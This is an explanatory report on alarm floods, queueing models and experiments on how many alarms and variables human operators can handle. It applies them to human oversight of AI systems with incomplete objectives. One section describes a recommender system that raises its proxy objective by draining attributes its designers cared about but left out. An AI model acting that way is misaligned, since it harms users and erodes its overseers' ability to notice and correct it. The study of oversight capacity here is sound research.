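# Alarm floods and attention limits in people who monitor many variables at once

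## Alarms, operators and incomplete AI objectives

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms reach an operator faster than the operator can deal with them. An operator is someone at a console, in a cockpit or at a radar position who monitors a process and acts on it. The term "alarm flood" is used mainly in refineries, chemical plants and power stations, but pilots and air traffic controllers face the same problem. Staff at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion there in July 1994, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Operators most need their alarm system during a process upset, which is also when most alarm systems fail, according to *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre.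 Some proposals for keeping AI systems in line with what people want would put a person in much the same position.

### What an operator watches

A console is a set of screens and controls, and it also defines what one operator is responsible for. It gives access to far more numbers than anyone could look at. *ALICE upgrades during the LHC Long Shutdown 2* (2023) reports that the control system of ALICE, a particle detector at the Large Hadron Collider, has about one million accessible parameters, and that its operator's main task is to react to the anomalies that the alert system shows. A single plot shows far fewer parameters. One standard plot at Fermilab, the American accelerator laboratory, usually shows four over a fifth of a second, according to the *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025).

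No one watches every variable. Automatic controllers hold the main ones near their targets, the operator looks at a handful, and alarms cover much of the rest. A computer compares each measurement with a limit and sounds an alarm when the measurement crosses it. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) lists the typical tasks of control-room operators as monitoring the process, managing alarms, diagnosing the problem and taking control actions. It adds that operators in heavily automated plants can spend long periods monitoring the process while doing little to run it. They may therefore have lost track of the process by the time an alarm sounds.

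In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a simulated plant small enough to understand as a whole. They built it to test language models in the operator's role, but it also illustrates how alarms behave. The plant turns isopropanol into acetone in a reactor and purifies the acetone in a distillation column. Eight automatic controllers keep it steady. Eleven interlocks, automatic protections that the models cannot override, act at dangerous limits, and six of them stop the plant. The alarms are set at thresholds that the process should reach before those limits, which gives the operator a chance to save production before an interlock acts.

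### What counts as an alarm

ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA), defines an alarm as an audible or visible signal to the operator of an equipment malfunction, process deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. *Alarm Management*, a guide from the consultancy exida, explains what each part of the definition excludes. A limit that only writes to a log is not an alarm, and neither is a message meant for a maintenance technician or a notice that a pump has stopped when the process requires it to be stopped. *Alarm Management* (2022), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), calls an alarm an intentional interruption. This description is useful because an interruption takes attention whether or not it was worth making.

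The alarm rate is the number of new alarms per operator in a stated period, usually ten minutes. By convention, a flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, and the IChemE Safety Centre counts it as over once the rate drops below five. The alarm rate is easy to measure, but it is only a proxy for whether the operator can manage the alarms, which is harder to measure. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001), written for offshore installations, cautions that even a low rate during an upset may be difficult if several alarms need a complex response. A dozen trivial alarms could presumably pass without much harm.

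A nuisance alarm needs no action because it is false, repeated or irrelevant to the current state of the plant. Some nuisance alarms chatter, switching on and off many times in a short period. Others are accurate but useless. After an emergency shutdown, for example, pumps stop and pressures fall as expected, and each of these events may set off an alarm. ISA's *Basic alarm design* (2024) warns that nuisance alarms can impair the operator's awareness and understanding of real abnormal conditions.

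Priority ranks alarms by their importance to the operator's tasks, so that the operator knows which to take first. This only works if few alarms have top priority. Foord's *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing to achieve the expected risk reduction* describes a Mediterranean gas platform with 6,000 alarms, 3,000 of them top priority. The operators said the priorities gave them no guidance.

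### Why one fault sets off many alarms

Suppose that the condenser at the top of the acetone plant's column loses most of its cooling. Normally the condenser turns rising vapour into liquid, and the liquid collects in a drum. From the drum, pumps send some of it back down the column (the reflux) and draw off the rest as product. Two balances from the model of Vyas and Mercangöz govern what happens next. The pressure $P$ at the top of the column changes as

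$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{V - F}{C},$$

where $V$ is the vapour arriving, $F$ is the rate at which the condenser liquefies it, and $C$ is a constant for the vapour space. The liquid $M$ in the drum changes as

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = F - (R + D),$$

where $R$ is the reflux and $D$ the product drawn off. The condensation rate $F$ appears in both equations, so a single fault in the condenser disturbs both the pressure and the drum.

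In normal running the reflux takes 80 kilomoles an hour and the product about 73, so the condenser must supply about 153. The fault cuts the condenser's cooling effectiveness to 0.2. The pressure controller responds by opening the cooling-water valve, but the valve is already about 60 per cent open. Opening it fully brings condensation back to only about a third of normal, or roughly 51 kilomoles an hour, if effectiveness was 1 before the fault and temperatures don't change. Vapour now arrives faster than it condenses, and the pressure rises towards its alarm limit. The drum also drains, even if the level controller shuts off the product entirely, because the reflux alone takes more than the condenser supplies. This sets off the drum's alarm, and perhaps a product-quality alarm once the reflux runs short.

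If the pressure reaches 1.35 bar, against a normal 1.0, an interlock stops the feed, the reactor's heating and outlet, and the column's steam. In a real plant, that shutdown would push levels and temperatures elsewhere out of their normal ranges and set off more alarms. All of these alarms stem from the cooling failure, so it would be a mistake to treat each one as a separate problem. The operator may not even be able to fix the problem from the console. In four of the scenarios with lost condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single action, among those they evaluated, that would have rescued the plant.

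Amazu and colleagues used a similar fault to create an alarm flood in their simulator experiment. It disabled part of the cooling in a simulated formaldehyde plant, and only a worker out in the plant could repair it. They asked the person at the console to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

A story from a 1990s survey of alarm systems by Bransby and Jenkins, reprinted by Foord, shows what an alarm flood is like for an operator. The plant and the people are invented, but Bransby and Jenkins based the operator's use of the alarm system on events that people reported to them and on behaviour during a real plant trip. A scaffolder slips and closes an air supply, which closes a valve, which trips a reactor. Over the next 20 minutes more than 600 alarms arrive, at over 30 a minute. The operator, Reg, keeps silencing the noise without looking at the alarm list, because he is busy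 trying to save the rest of the unit. After half an hour he pages quickly through eight pages of alarms, over half of them high priority. In the middle of the fifth page he misses a high level alarm for a surge tank, the only warning of an unrelated fault. A fitter had left a temporary change in the logic of the tank's vent system, and the story ends with a gas release that reaches a source of ignition.

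### Variables, configured alarms and arriving alarms

Discussions of operator load tend to conflate the number of variables a plant measures, the number of alarms configured, and the number of alarms that arrive per minute. The acetone plant measures 34 variables and has 22 configured alarms. Its alarm rate may be zero for hours and then jump within minutes of the loss of a condenser.

Full-sized plants have thousands of configured alarms. OE Digital's trade press article *Cause for alarm* reports that a typical control system on an offshore platform had more than 10,000 alarms across more than 5,000 points. The number of alarms depends at least as much on engineers' decisions as on the machinery. Foord reports that nuclear submarines have only about 30 alarms, all for deviations that could kill someone or sink the boat, and that naval engineers class the thousands of other possible deviations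 as warnings.

The number of alarms configured in a plant is a poor guide to how many an operator will receive. If each of 10,000 alarms went off once a year, at evenly spaced times, the operator would get only about 27 a day, or one every 53 minutes. But Reg had a single alarm that came back every 15 seconds, or 40 times in ten minutes, which is enough to count as a flood under the usual convention. Real alarms also come in clusters because they share causes, as the condenser example shows. ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms* therefore sets no correct number of alarms for a plant. The worry about configuring too many is that too many will activate at once. The state of the plant matters too, and the checklist in HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, includes the question of whether overload is a particular problem during start-up and shutdown.

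Most of the evidence about human limits concerns incoming alarms. The published limits are mainly on alarm rates, and a simulated flood tests how people cope with a burst of signals. None of this directly measures how many variables a person can watch without alarms. An operator who gets ten alarms in ten minutes may be responsible for thousands of variables and may be coping perfectly well, so that figure does not mean a person can watch only ten variables.

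### An objective with something missing

People who write an objective for an AI system to optimise will leave things out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, call this "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps. Nobody thinks of every case, and writing down even the foreseeable ones takes effort. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how a system can do harm by changing things its objective does not mention. In its example, the designers of a service that recommends content care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The proxy objective they give the system includes only the first two. All four draw on the same limited attention and screen space, so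 the system can raise the attributes in its objective by taking these resources from the other two. Overall value to the designers rises at first, levels off, and then falls below its starting point. The same thing happens in the model whichever two attributes the designers pick.

One proposed remedy is for a human overseer to keep correcting the objective. The overseer watches the AI system, can change its objective or stop it, and periodically adds what the objective missed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such updating can in theory produce value for the human, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare planned revision to signing a deliberately incomplete contract in the expectation of renegotiating it. But overseers can add a neglected attribute in time only if they notice it getting worse, so they must monitor everything that matters, including things that nobody wrote down. They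 have to watch many variables, as a console operator does, but their job is harder in one respect. Engineers decided in advance what the plant should measure and where to set the alarm limits, whereas an attribute that everyone forgot probably has no alarm and may have no instrument.

Whether the remedy is practical depends on how an overseer's performance changes as they watch more attributes. If performance collapses past some threshold, the number of attributes per overseer needs a hard cap. If it declines gradually, the limit could be more flexible, because someone could weigh the loss in performance from each extra attribute against the benefit of watching it. If performance holds up, the difficulty lies in something other than attention. Control rooms, cockpits and radar rooms can supply evidence on this, but mostly about people who respond to signals that others designed for them.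 That evidence may apply to an overseer only for attributes that someone has managed to turn into alarms.

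## Estimating how many variables one person can watch

Before building anything, an engineer can estimate how many variables a person can watch by adding up the time each variable needs. The psychologist John Senders published the best-known method in 1964. He assumed that the watcher can look at only one instrument at a time and has to look at each one often enough to know what it is doing. If the looks take more time than is available, the person has too much to watch.

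### A time budget for looking

How often the watcher must look depends on how fast the variable fluctuates. Engineers describe this by the variable's bandwidth, which is the frequency of its fastest fluctuation in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). A variable with a bandwidth of 0.1 Hz takes at least ten seconds to swing up and down once. According to the sampling theorem, a result from communications engineering, regular readings are enough to reconstruct a signal if there are at least two of them for each cycle of its fastest fluctuation. A variable of bandwidth $W$ therefore needs $2W$ looks a second. If each look lasts $d$ seconds, the variable takes up a fraction $2Wd$ of the watcher's time, and a set of variables fits only if

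$$\sum_i 2 W_i d_i \le 1.$$

*An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) puts the average look at an aircraft-type instrument at about 0.4 seconds, including the time to move the eyes from the previous instrument. A variable with a bandwidth of 0.1 Hz needs 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 looks a second, which takes 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8 per cent, of the watcher's time. One person can therefore watch at most twelve such variables, since twelve take 96 per cent of the time and thirteen would take 104 per cent. The total bandwidth matters more than the number of variables. At 0.4 seconds a look, the limit is 1.25 Hz, which a single very fast-changing instrument could use up.

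The answer also depends heavily on the length of a look. In the theory of Senders and colleagues, a look lasts

$$d = K \log_2 \frac{A}{E} + C,$$

where $A$ is the typical size of the fluctuations, $E$ is the error the watcher can tolerate, $K$ is the time needed to take in one bit of information, and $C$ is a fixed time for moving the eyes. They thought 0.2 seconds per bit was reasonable. With $C$ at 0.1 seconds, reading a dial to within half the size of its fluctuations takes 0.3 seconds. Reading it to within an eighth takes 0.7 seconds, and then only seven of the 0.1 Hz variables fit. This part of the theory is a rough guide at best, because their attempt to test how precision affects looking time failed.

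Many variables in a process plant change much more slowly than 0.1 Hz, and for these the time it takes to find a value can matter far more than the time it takes to read it. Suppose the level in a tank takes at least ten minutes to rise and fall. At 0.4 seconds a look, the formula gives a limit of 750 such levels for one person. That is unrealistic, because nobody could remember 750 readings or fit 750 dials within an eye movement of each other. If the operator needs five seconds to open the right display and find the number, the limit drops to 60, with no time left to act on the readings.

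### How people sampled real dials

Senders tested his idea on five undergraduates, who watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a switch whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. *Visual sampling processes revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reports that the students' looks per second rose almost perfectly linearly with bandwidth, by 2.44 for each extra hertz, compared with the 2 that the theory predicts.

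The theory fit less well when Senders and colleagues gave high-school students six dials, with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz that added up to 1.20 Hz, or 96 per cent of the budget. They filmed the students' eyes at 12 frames a second. Because film cannot distinguish two consecutive looks at the same dial from one long look, the theory's predictions have to be lowered before they can be compared with the counts. With that correction, the theory predicts about 0.58 visible looks a second at the fastest dial and 0.06 at the slowest. The three students whose data were usable averaged 0.49 and 0.22, so they looked at the fastest dial somewhat less often than predicted and at the slowest nearly four times as often.

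Forgetting might explain the extra looks. An ideal watcher would leave about 17 seconds between looks at the slowest dial, but a person may forget the last reading before then and have to check again. If so, every variable needs some minimum amount of attention, however slowly it changes, and the budget allows too little for slow variables.

Bandwidth also leaves out how predictable a signal is. The six dials swung rather like pendulums because Senders and colleagues had made the signals by adding sine waves. When they switched to filtered random noise, the total bandwidth rose by only 0.06 Hz, but the students called the new signals "much harder". The two students whose films the researchers analysed looked away from the dials about 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent in the other experiments. Their glances also followed the theory more closely. A plant variable that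 drifts in a familiar way is presumably easier to watch than its bandwidth suggests.

Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment on a computer screen with 86 university students and a modern eye tracker. Looking rates closely matched those from the 1960s. This time the researchers also measured how many threshold crossings people caught. In theory the students had just enough time to watch all six dials, but they caught only 48 per cent of the crossings in the first 90-second video and 51 per cent in the last.

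The test was hard because pointers crossed their thresholds about once a second, and a key press counted only if it came within half a second of the crossing. The students had practised for 20 seconds on a single dial, whereas Senders's original group kept getting better at detection for about 20 hours. Even so, a sum below 1 doesn't guarantee that the watcher will catch the important events.

### Why operators can manage with fewer looks

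The budget can also be too strict. An operator usually needs to know only whether a variable is about to cross a limit, not everything it has done. Senders and colleagues themselves pointed out that the original theory missed this. They developed several models of what they called conditional sampling, in which the time until the next look depends on the last reading.

In the simplest of these, the watcher should look again when

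$$rY + n\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2} = L.$$

Here $Y$ is the last reading minus the variable's average, $L$ is the limit, and $\sigma$ is the variable's standard deviation, which measures how widely it fluctuates. The correlation $r$ between the last reading and the present value starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as time passes. The first term on the left is therefore the best guess at the present value. The second is a margin for uncertainty that grows with time, and $n$ depends on how much risk the watcher will accept.

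Suppose that the limit is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, that the watcher accepts a risk of about 2.3 per cent ($n = 2$), and that the correlation decays exponentially with a time constant of one minute. After a reading at the average, the watcher can wait 25 seconds before looking again. After a reading halfway to the limit, the wait is only about five seconds. If the limit were two standard deviations above the average, the watcher would not need to look again after a reading at the average, because the risk would never rise above 2.3 per cent. So a plant that runs well inside its limits takes less watching than one that runs close to them. The simple budget misses this difference because the bandwidth is the same in all these cases.

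People seem to watch in roughly this way. Eisma and colleagues found that their students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. Fast-moving pointers also drew looks, even on dials that usually moved slowly. The students had probably noticed the movement out of the corner of an eye, and so got some information without looking directly at the dial. A later replication, *Expectancy or Salience?* (2023), concluded that both bandwidth and salience, meaning how much something stands out, drive attention in this task. People still look more often at faster signals, a finding that *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* describes as "manifestly replicable", but these results undermine the idea that they look at regular intervals.

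Another objection is that operators look most at what would be most harmful to miss. In Jaime Carbonell's 1966 model, the watcher looks at whichever instrument has the highest risk, which is the chance that it has crossed its limit multiplied by the harm if it has. The risk grows while nobody is looking at the instrument. This is surely a sensible way to watch, but it's harder to show that people do it. A classic study of 40 pilots took the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance. As Eisma and colleagues explain, the pilots may simply have looked at the instruments that moved fastest, and nobody can check because the study did not record the readings. Their own experiment doesn't show whether importance affects where people look, since all six of their dials mattered equally.

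Operators can also look less often when two variables move together, because a look at one reveals something about the other. Senders and colleagues tested this by making two of the six dials move with a correlation of 0.9. The students spent only about 7 per cent less time looking at the pair than the researchers would have expected for two independent signals, and four of the five students never noticed the connection.

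That result may underrate real operators, who know why their instruments move together. An operator at the acetone plant who understands the condenser could check the column's pressure and infer much about the drum below it. But that inference fails when a fault breaks the connection between them. A leak in the drum, for example, would lower its level without showing up in the pressure reading. Counting correlated variables as one when setting someone's load would therefore be risky, at least where an important fault could make them stop moving together.

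The evidence for grouping instruments is better. Eisma and colleagues arranged dials with the same six bandwidths in seven layouts. Each extra hertz of bandwidth added 1.00 looks a second when the fast dials were in the middle, but only 0.44 when they were in the corners, because the students favoured whatever was central. Layout had a smaller effect on performance, with students catching 53 per cent of crossings in the easiest layout and 48 per cent in the hardest.

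Senders and colleagues also replaced one dial's pointer with an indicator that showed only whether the signal was above or below its limit. Three of the five students looked at it much less, but one looked at it much more, and on average the students looked at it only slightly less. They still had to look at the indicator to find out whether it had changed. The researchers expected a larger reduction from a signal that people could notice without looking straight at it. With an audible alarm, the operator can ignore the variable until the alarm sounds. The operator's load then depends on how often alarms sound and how long each one takes to deal with.

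### Alarms as a queue

If an operator can deal with only one alarm at a time, the others have to wait. Senders and colleagues had already suggested treating attention as a queue, and the same mathematics applies to alarms. Utilisation is the share of the operator's time that alarms take up, or the arrival rate multiplied by the handling time:

$$u = \lambda s,$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of alarms arriving per second and $s$ is the average number of seconds needed to handle one.

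The average time $T$ from an alarm's arrival to its completion follows in two steps. A new alarm finds, on average, $N$ unfinished alarms ahead of it. Each takes $s$ seconds, and then the new alarm takes $s$ seconds of its own, so $T = s + Ns$. The average number of unfinished alarms is also the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one stays unfinished, so $N = \lambda T$. Substituting this into the first equation gives $T = s + uT$, and therefore

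$$T = \frac{s}{1-u}.$$

With a handling time of 20 seconds, a round number chosen for illustration, the formula gives these results:

| Utilisation | Alarms in ten minutes | Average time to completion |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 10 | 30 seconds |
| 50% | 15 | 40 seconds |
| 80% | 24 | 100 seconds |
| 90% | 27 | 200 seconds |
| 95% | 28.5 | 400 seconds |

Going from 15 alarms to 27 adds 80 per cent more work but makes the average time to completion five times as long, because an operator can clear a backlog only in spare time. Suppose five alarms, or 100 seconds of work, have piled up by chance. At 50 per cent utilisation, half the operator's time is spare, so the backlog takes about 200 seconds to clear. At 90 per cent, only a tenth is spare, so it takes about 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. More alarms will probably bunch together before then. The operator is still keeping up on average,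 but some alarms will wait far too long.

The table also shows how much the workload at the usual flood threshold depends on handling time. Ten alarms in ten minutes take up a third of the operator's time if each needs 20 seconds, and all of it if each needs a minute. At a minute each, the queue never reaches a stable length.

The formula assumes that alarms arrive at random and independently of each other, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that handling times vary a lot, with many short ones and a few long ones, and that the operator handles every alarm, one at a time, without speeding up or slowing down under pressure. Some of these assumptions matter less than others. For example, if every alarm took exactly 20 seconds, the average time to completion at 90 per cent utilisation would be 110 seconds instead of 200, but it would still rise steeply near full load.

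The assumption that alarms arrive independently is much more serious, because alarms with a common cause arrive together. If the loss of a condenser sets off 15 alarms at once and nothing else happens for an hour, utilisation over that hour is only about 8 per cent, and the formula predicts an average time to completion of 22 seconds. The actual average would be 160 seconds, and the operator would finish the last alarm after five minutes. An average rate over a long period can therefore hide the kind of event that alarm systems exist for.

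In a severe flood, utilisation exceeds 1 and the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows for as long as the flood lasts. At 20 seconds each, the 600 alarms in Bransby and Jenkins's story would have taken Reg over three hours. But an operator who recognises that 15 alarms come from one failed condenser can answer them with one response, so the number of separate problems is a better measure of the work than the number of alarms, provided that the operator can tell which alarms belong together.

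Watching variables and answering alarms also compete for the same time. Eight variables at 0.1 Hz take up 64 per cent of it. Ten alarms in ten minutes, at 20 seconds each, take up another 33 per cent, for a total of 97 per cent. A ninth variable would push the total past 100 per cent. This total counts some time twice, because dealing with an alarm often involves looking at variables the operator would have checked anyway. Even so, an operator whose time is filled by watching variables has none left for alarms.

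### Vigilance, memory and tracking

A low load has its own problems. Senders and colleagues meant their theory for people working near their limit and said that underload was harder to analyse. They saw some of its effects by accident when one student's fastest dial stopped working during filming. She looked at the dead dial 20 times in the first minute, five times in the fourth and not at all in the tenth. She was right to stop because the dial wasn't moving, but an operator might also stop checking a variable that has been steady for months and is about to become important.

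Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiments on sustained attention in the 1940s. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer step around a blank dial and had to report its occasional double steps. They missed more of them after the first half-hour, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They had one variable to watch and almost nothing to do, so anyone estimating their load from a time budget would have expected no difficulty. The safest load for an operator is therefore probably not the lowest one.

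Working memory, the store that holds information while a person uses it, limits how much an operator can keep in mind between looks. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan put its capacity at about four chunks. A chunk is whatever a person remembers as a single unit, so an expert may fit several related readings into one. Researchers disagree about the size of the limit and even about whether a fixed limit exists. *Resource Limitations in Visual Cognition*, by Liverence and Franconeri, reports that many classic studies suggested a maximum of three or four objects for both visual attention and visual working memory, while researchers in a number of newer studies argue for a continuous resource that people can spread over any number of objects. On the newer view, an operator who holds more values in mind would remember each of them less precisely, and memory would not fail at any particular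 number.

Experiments on tracking moving objects are relevant to the same dispute. Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm introduced the standard task in 1988. The experimenter marks a few objects on a screen as targets. Then all the objects look identical and move around, and when they stop, the participant has to pick out the targets. People could usually track about four, and some researchers took this as evidence that the mind has a fixed set of pointers for following objects.

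Alvarez and Franconeri (2007), in *How many objects can you track?*, found that people could track up to eight slow-moving objects, but only one when the objects moved fast enough. This could be because fast objects are more likely to pass close to each other and cause confusion. *Tracking a single fast-moving object exhausts attentional resources* reports experiments that kept the objects far apart to rule this out. The top speed at which people could track two targets was still much lower than the top speed for one, as expected if the targets share a limited resource.

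These experiments test whether people can follow identical objects around a screen for several seconds. An operator has to read values, understand what they mean and act on them over a whole shift, so neither four nor eight is a sensible limit on the number of variables at a console. But the operator's limit probably also depends on speed, as it did in the experiments. In Senders's budget, too, doubling the bandwidth of each variable halves the number a person can watch. Any estimate of that number should therefore include how fast the variables change.

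## Testing operators as alarms and monitored objects increase

Estimates like these depend on guesses, such as how long an operator needs for each alarm. One way to check them is to give people more and more alarms until they fall behind. In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, published guidelines that described fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after an upset as manageable and more than 20 as hard to cope with. ISA later used similar figures. These became the industry's usual limits, but EEMUA's numbers were mostly consensus estimates rather than results of such tests, according to David Strobhar, an engineer who specialises in operator performance, in an interview in Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010). The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of process companies,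 control-system vendors and academics, commissioned two experiments from Louisiana State University to test these numbers. Strobhar and Craig Harvey, who ran the research at the university, describe both experiments in Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*.

### Students at a pipeline simulator

*Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010) reports the first experiment. Thirty-nine student volunteers each ran a simulated liquid pipeline through ten scenarios, which covered five alarm rates (1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 alarms in ten minutes) and two ways of listing the alarms. One list showed them in order of arrival, with colours for priority, and the other grouped them by priority. The researchers measured how quickly the students acknowledged alarms and started corrective action, and how accurately they responded.

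Response times were almost identical at the four lowest rates. At 20 alarms they were significantly longer, and Uhack calls the drop in performance "severe". The drop was smaller with the grouped list. Automation World reports that the students performed about 40 per cent better with it at that rate than with the chronological list. At 20 alarms the students reached the important alarms sooner by leaving the unimportant ones for longer. Accuracy also varied significantly with the alarm rate and the display.

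This looks like a threshold somewhere between 10 and 20 alarms, but a smooth curve could produce much the same result. If each alarm takes 20 seconds to handle, the queueing formula $T = s/(1-u)$ predicts average completion times of 21, 21, 24, 30 and 60 seconds at the five rates, with no threshold anywhere on the curve. A test at only those five rates might still miss the small differences at the low rates and then find a large jump at the end, partly because the last step adds 10 alarms.

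The students' times changed less as alarms increased than the formula predicts, possibly because of how the alarms were spaced. The formula assumes random spacing. If the simulator spaced them evenly instead, an alarm would have to wait only when the gap between alarms was shorter than the time needed to handle one. That gap is one minute with ten alarms in ten minutes and half a minute with 20.

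Strobhar and Harvey acknowledge that the experiment had weaknesses. The participants were students, and each scenario lasted only ten minutes, which gives a backlog little time to grow. A third of the alarms were high priority, whereas EEMUA and ISA recommend about 5 per cent, so the students faced many more high-priority alarms than an operator would in a well-designed plant with the same alarm rate.

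### Professional operators for an hour at a time

The second experiment used professionals, longer scenarios and the recommended mix of priorities. Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, tested 25 pipeline and refinery operators at 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. Each operator ran six one-hour scenarios, according to a conference paper of the same title by Buddaraju, Harvey and Knapp (2011). At the highest rate, an operator receives 180 alarms in an hour, of which about nine are high priority, 27 medium and 144 low.

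When the number of alarms doubled from the lowest rate to the highest, the operators' average time per alarm rose by only about a third, from 19 seconds to almost 26. Buddaraju found a significant difference in response time between 25 alarms and 30, and at 30 a queue began to form. Strobhar and Harvey attributed the queue to the extra time operators needed to assess new alarms. Even then, the operators responded to high- and medium-priority alarms about as quickly as before, because they spent less time on the low-priority ones.

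The times of 19 and 26 seconds aren't fully comparable, because Buddaraju used only the chronological list at 15 alarms and only the grouped list at 30. At the rates where he tested both lists, average times were slightly shorter with the grouped one, but not significantly. The slowdown might therefore have been a little larger if everyone had used the same list at both rates.

The professionals' accuracy also matters, because an operator can keep up with a high alarm rate by answering carelessly. Buddaraju measured accuracy, but the differences he reports in his abstract are in response time. His finding that professionals kept up at 25 alarms is therefore evidence about speed, and anyone setting a limit for a real console should also check for wrong responses.

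### Whether the 26 seconds include waiting

If 30 alarms arrive every ten minutes and each takes 26 seconds, an operator has 780 seconds of work to do in 600 seconds. The operator would finish about 23 alarms and carry seven over into the next ten minutes. At this rate, about 42 alarms would be waiting after an hour, and clearing them would take another 18 minutes even if no more arrived. If operators had not slowed from 19 seconds per alarm to 26, the same 30 alarms would have taken 570 seconds and no backlog would have built up.

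But the calculation works only if 26 seconds is the time an operator spent working on each alarm. Strobhar and Harvey do not say in Chemical Processing whether it also includes the time the alarm spent waiting. Their explanation of the queue suggests working time alone, because they say each alarm took longer to assess. The student experiment suggests that waiting is included, because response time there meant the time taken to start corrective action. If Buddaraju likewise started timing when the alarm appeared, his 26 seconds include any wait.

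If they do, the backlog of seven disappears. The average number of unfinished alarms is then only

$$N = \lambda T = \frac{30}{600} \times 26 = 1.3.$$

A queue that averages 1.3 alarms is short and stable. An operator with dozens of alarms waiting could not respond to them an average of 26 seconds after they arrived, unless the average excluded unanswered alarms.

Rearranging the queueing formula gives a rough idea of how long the operators would have spent on each alarm in that case:

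$$s = \frac{T}{1+\lambda T}.$$

The result, which is only indicative, is about 13 seconds at the lowest rate and 11 at the highest, with utilisation of 32 and 57 per cent. This would mean that the operators did not slow down and that their response times rose only because more alarms had to wait behind others. Even at the highest rate, they would have had over 40 per cent of their time free, which is hard to reconcile with the queue that Strobhar and Harvey describe.

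The measured times may also understate the work per alarm, because timing may have stopped when the operator began corrective action and so missed anything done afterwards. Given these uncertainties, the queue that the researchers observed at 30 alarms is better evidence than the calculated backlog of seven. It indicates that 30 alarms in ten minutes is about the most that a professional with no other work can handle, or slightly too many.

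### Why the breaking point moves

The professionals also repeated part of the student experiment. The two groups performed about the same at ten alarms in ten minutes, but the professionals were about twice as fast at 20. A trainee and a veteran could easily seem equally capable during a quiet shift, so a test of how much someone can handle needs to use the alarm rates that occur in an upset.

The display also affected performance, but not consistently. Grouping alarms by priority helped the students a lot at 20 alarms but made no significant difference to the professionals' response times. Strobhar and Harvey suggest this is because the professionals had so few urgent alarms. They saw one or two high-priority alarms among 30 in ten minutes, while the students saw three or four among only ten. Grouping urgent alarms is presumably less useful when there are so few to find. In a later experiment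 at the same university, Datta (2014), in *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response*, gave 31 participants one of three displays at ten or 20 alarms in ten minutes. A revised version of the grouped list produced the shortest response times, and accuracy also differed significantly between displays. A limit measured with one alarm list may therefore be wrong for another.

Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, found that the rate at which information appeared affected how well people detected target alarms, but the share of alarms that were targets did not. Targets made up 2, 6 or 10 per cent of the total, and the information appeared at intervals of one, four or eight seconds. Even the slowest rate is equivalent to 75 alarms in ten minutes, far above anything in the Louisiana experiments, and participants only had to detect the targets. Still, the result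 gives some reason to count irrelevant alarms in an operator's load, since people have to look at them to find out that they are irrelevant.

Other duties probably affect the breaking point the most. Operators monitor the process, adjust controls, talk to colleagues in the plant and do paperwork, but the Louisiana experiments were designed to exclude these duties. The table shows how many alarms would fit into ten minutes if the professionals' 19 and 26 seconds were all working time.

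| Share of time on other duties | Alarms that fit at 19 seconds each | Alarms that fit at 26 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 23 |
| A quarter | 23 | 17 |
| Half | 15 | 11 |

An operator who spends half their time on other work would thus run out of time at 11 to 15 alarms in ten minutes. That is close to the industry's limit of ten, though the same operator could handle two or three times that limit with nothing else to do.

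This helps to explain a disagreement about what the experiments imply. Strobhar and Harvey call the EEMUA and ISA limits conservative. Strobhar goes further in *How to Build a Better Operator* (Hand, 2012), suggesting that the limit could be closer to 20 to 25 alarms in ten minutes with better operators and better displays. Yet *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (2015), the journal article on the student experiment, recommends no more than one alarm a minute. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) describes an earlier analysis in which Reising, Downs and Bayn coded video recordings of operators responding to upsets in training simulators. Two models of human performance led them to conclude that EEMUA's limit of ten alarms in ten minutes was reasonable.

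Both positions are defensible because they assume different conditions. Twenty to 25 alarms may be about right for an experienced person who does nothing but answer alarms. A limit of ten allows for novices, poor displays and an operator's other work during an upset. Strobhar and Harvey themselves say that any target for alarm rates should specify the workload it assumes from other tasks. The companies that helped to fund the research would find a higher limit easier to meet, which is a reason to be careful before treating 25 as safe, though not to reject the measurements.

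### Adding objects to supervise

A person's load can also grow because there is more to monitor, even if new events arrive no faster. Cummings and Guerlain tested this by having 42 US Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles. The missiles flew themselves, but participants had to redirect them in flight when urgent targets appeared, while also doing secondary tasks. New targets appeared every two or four minutes, depending on the condition.

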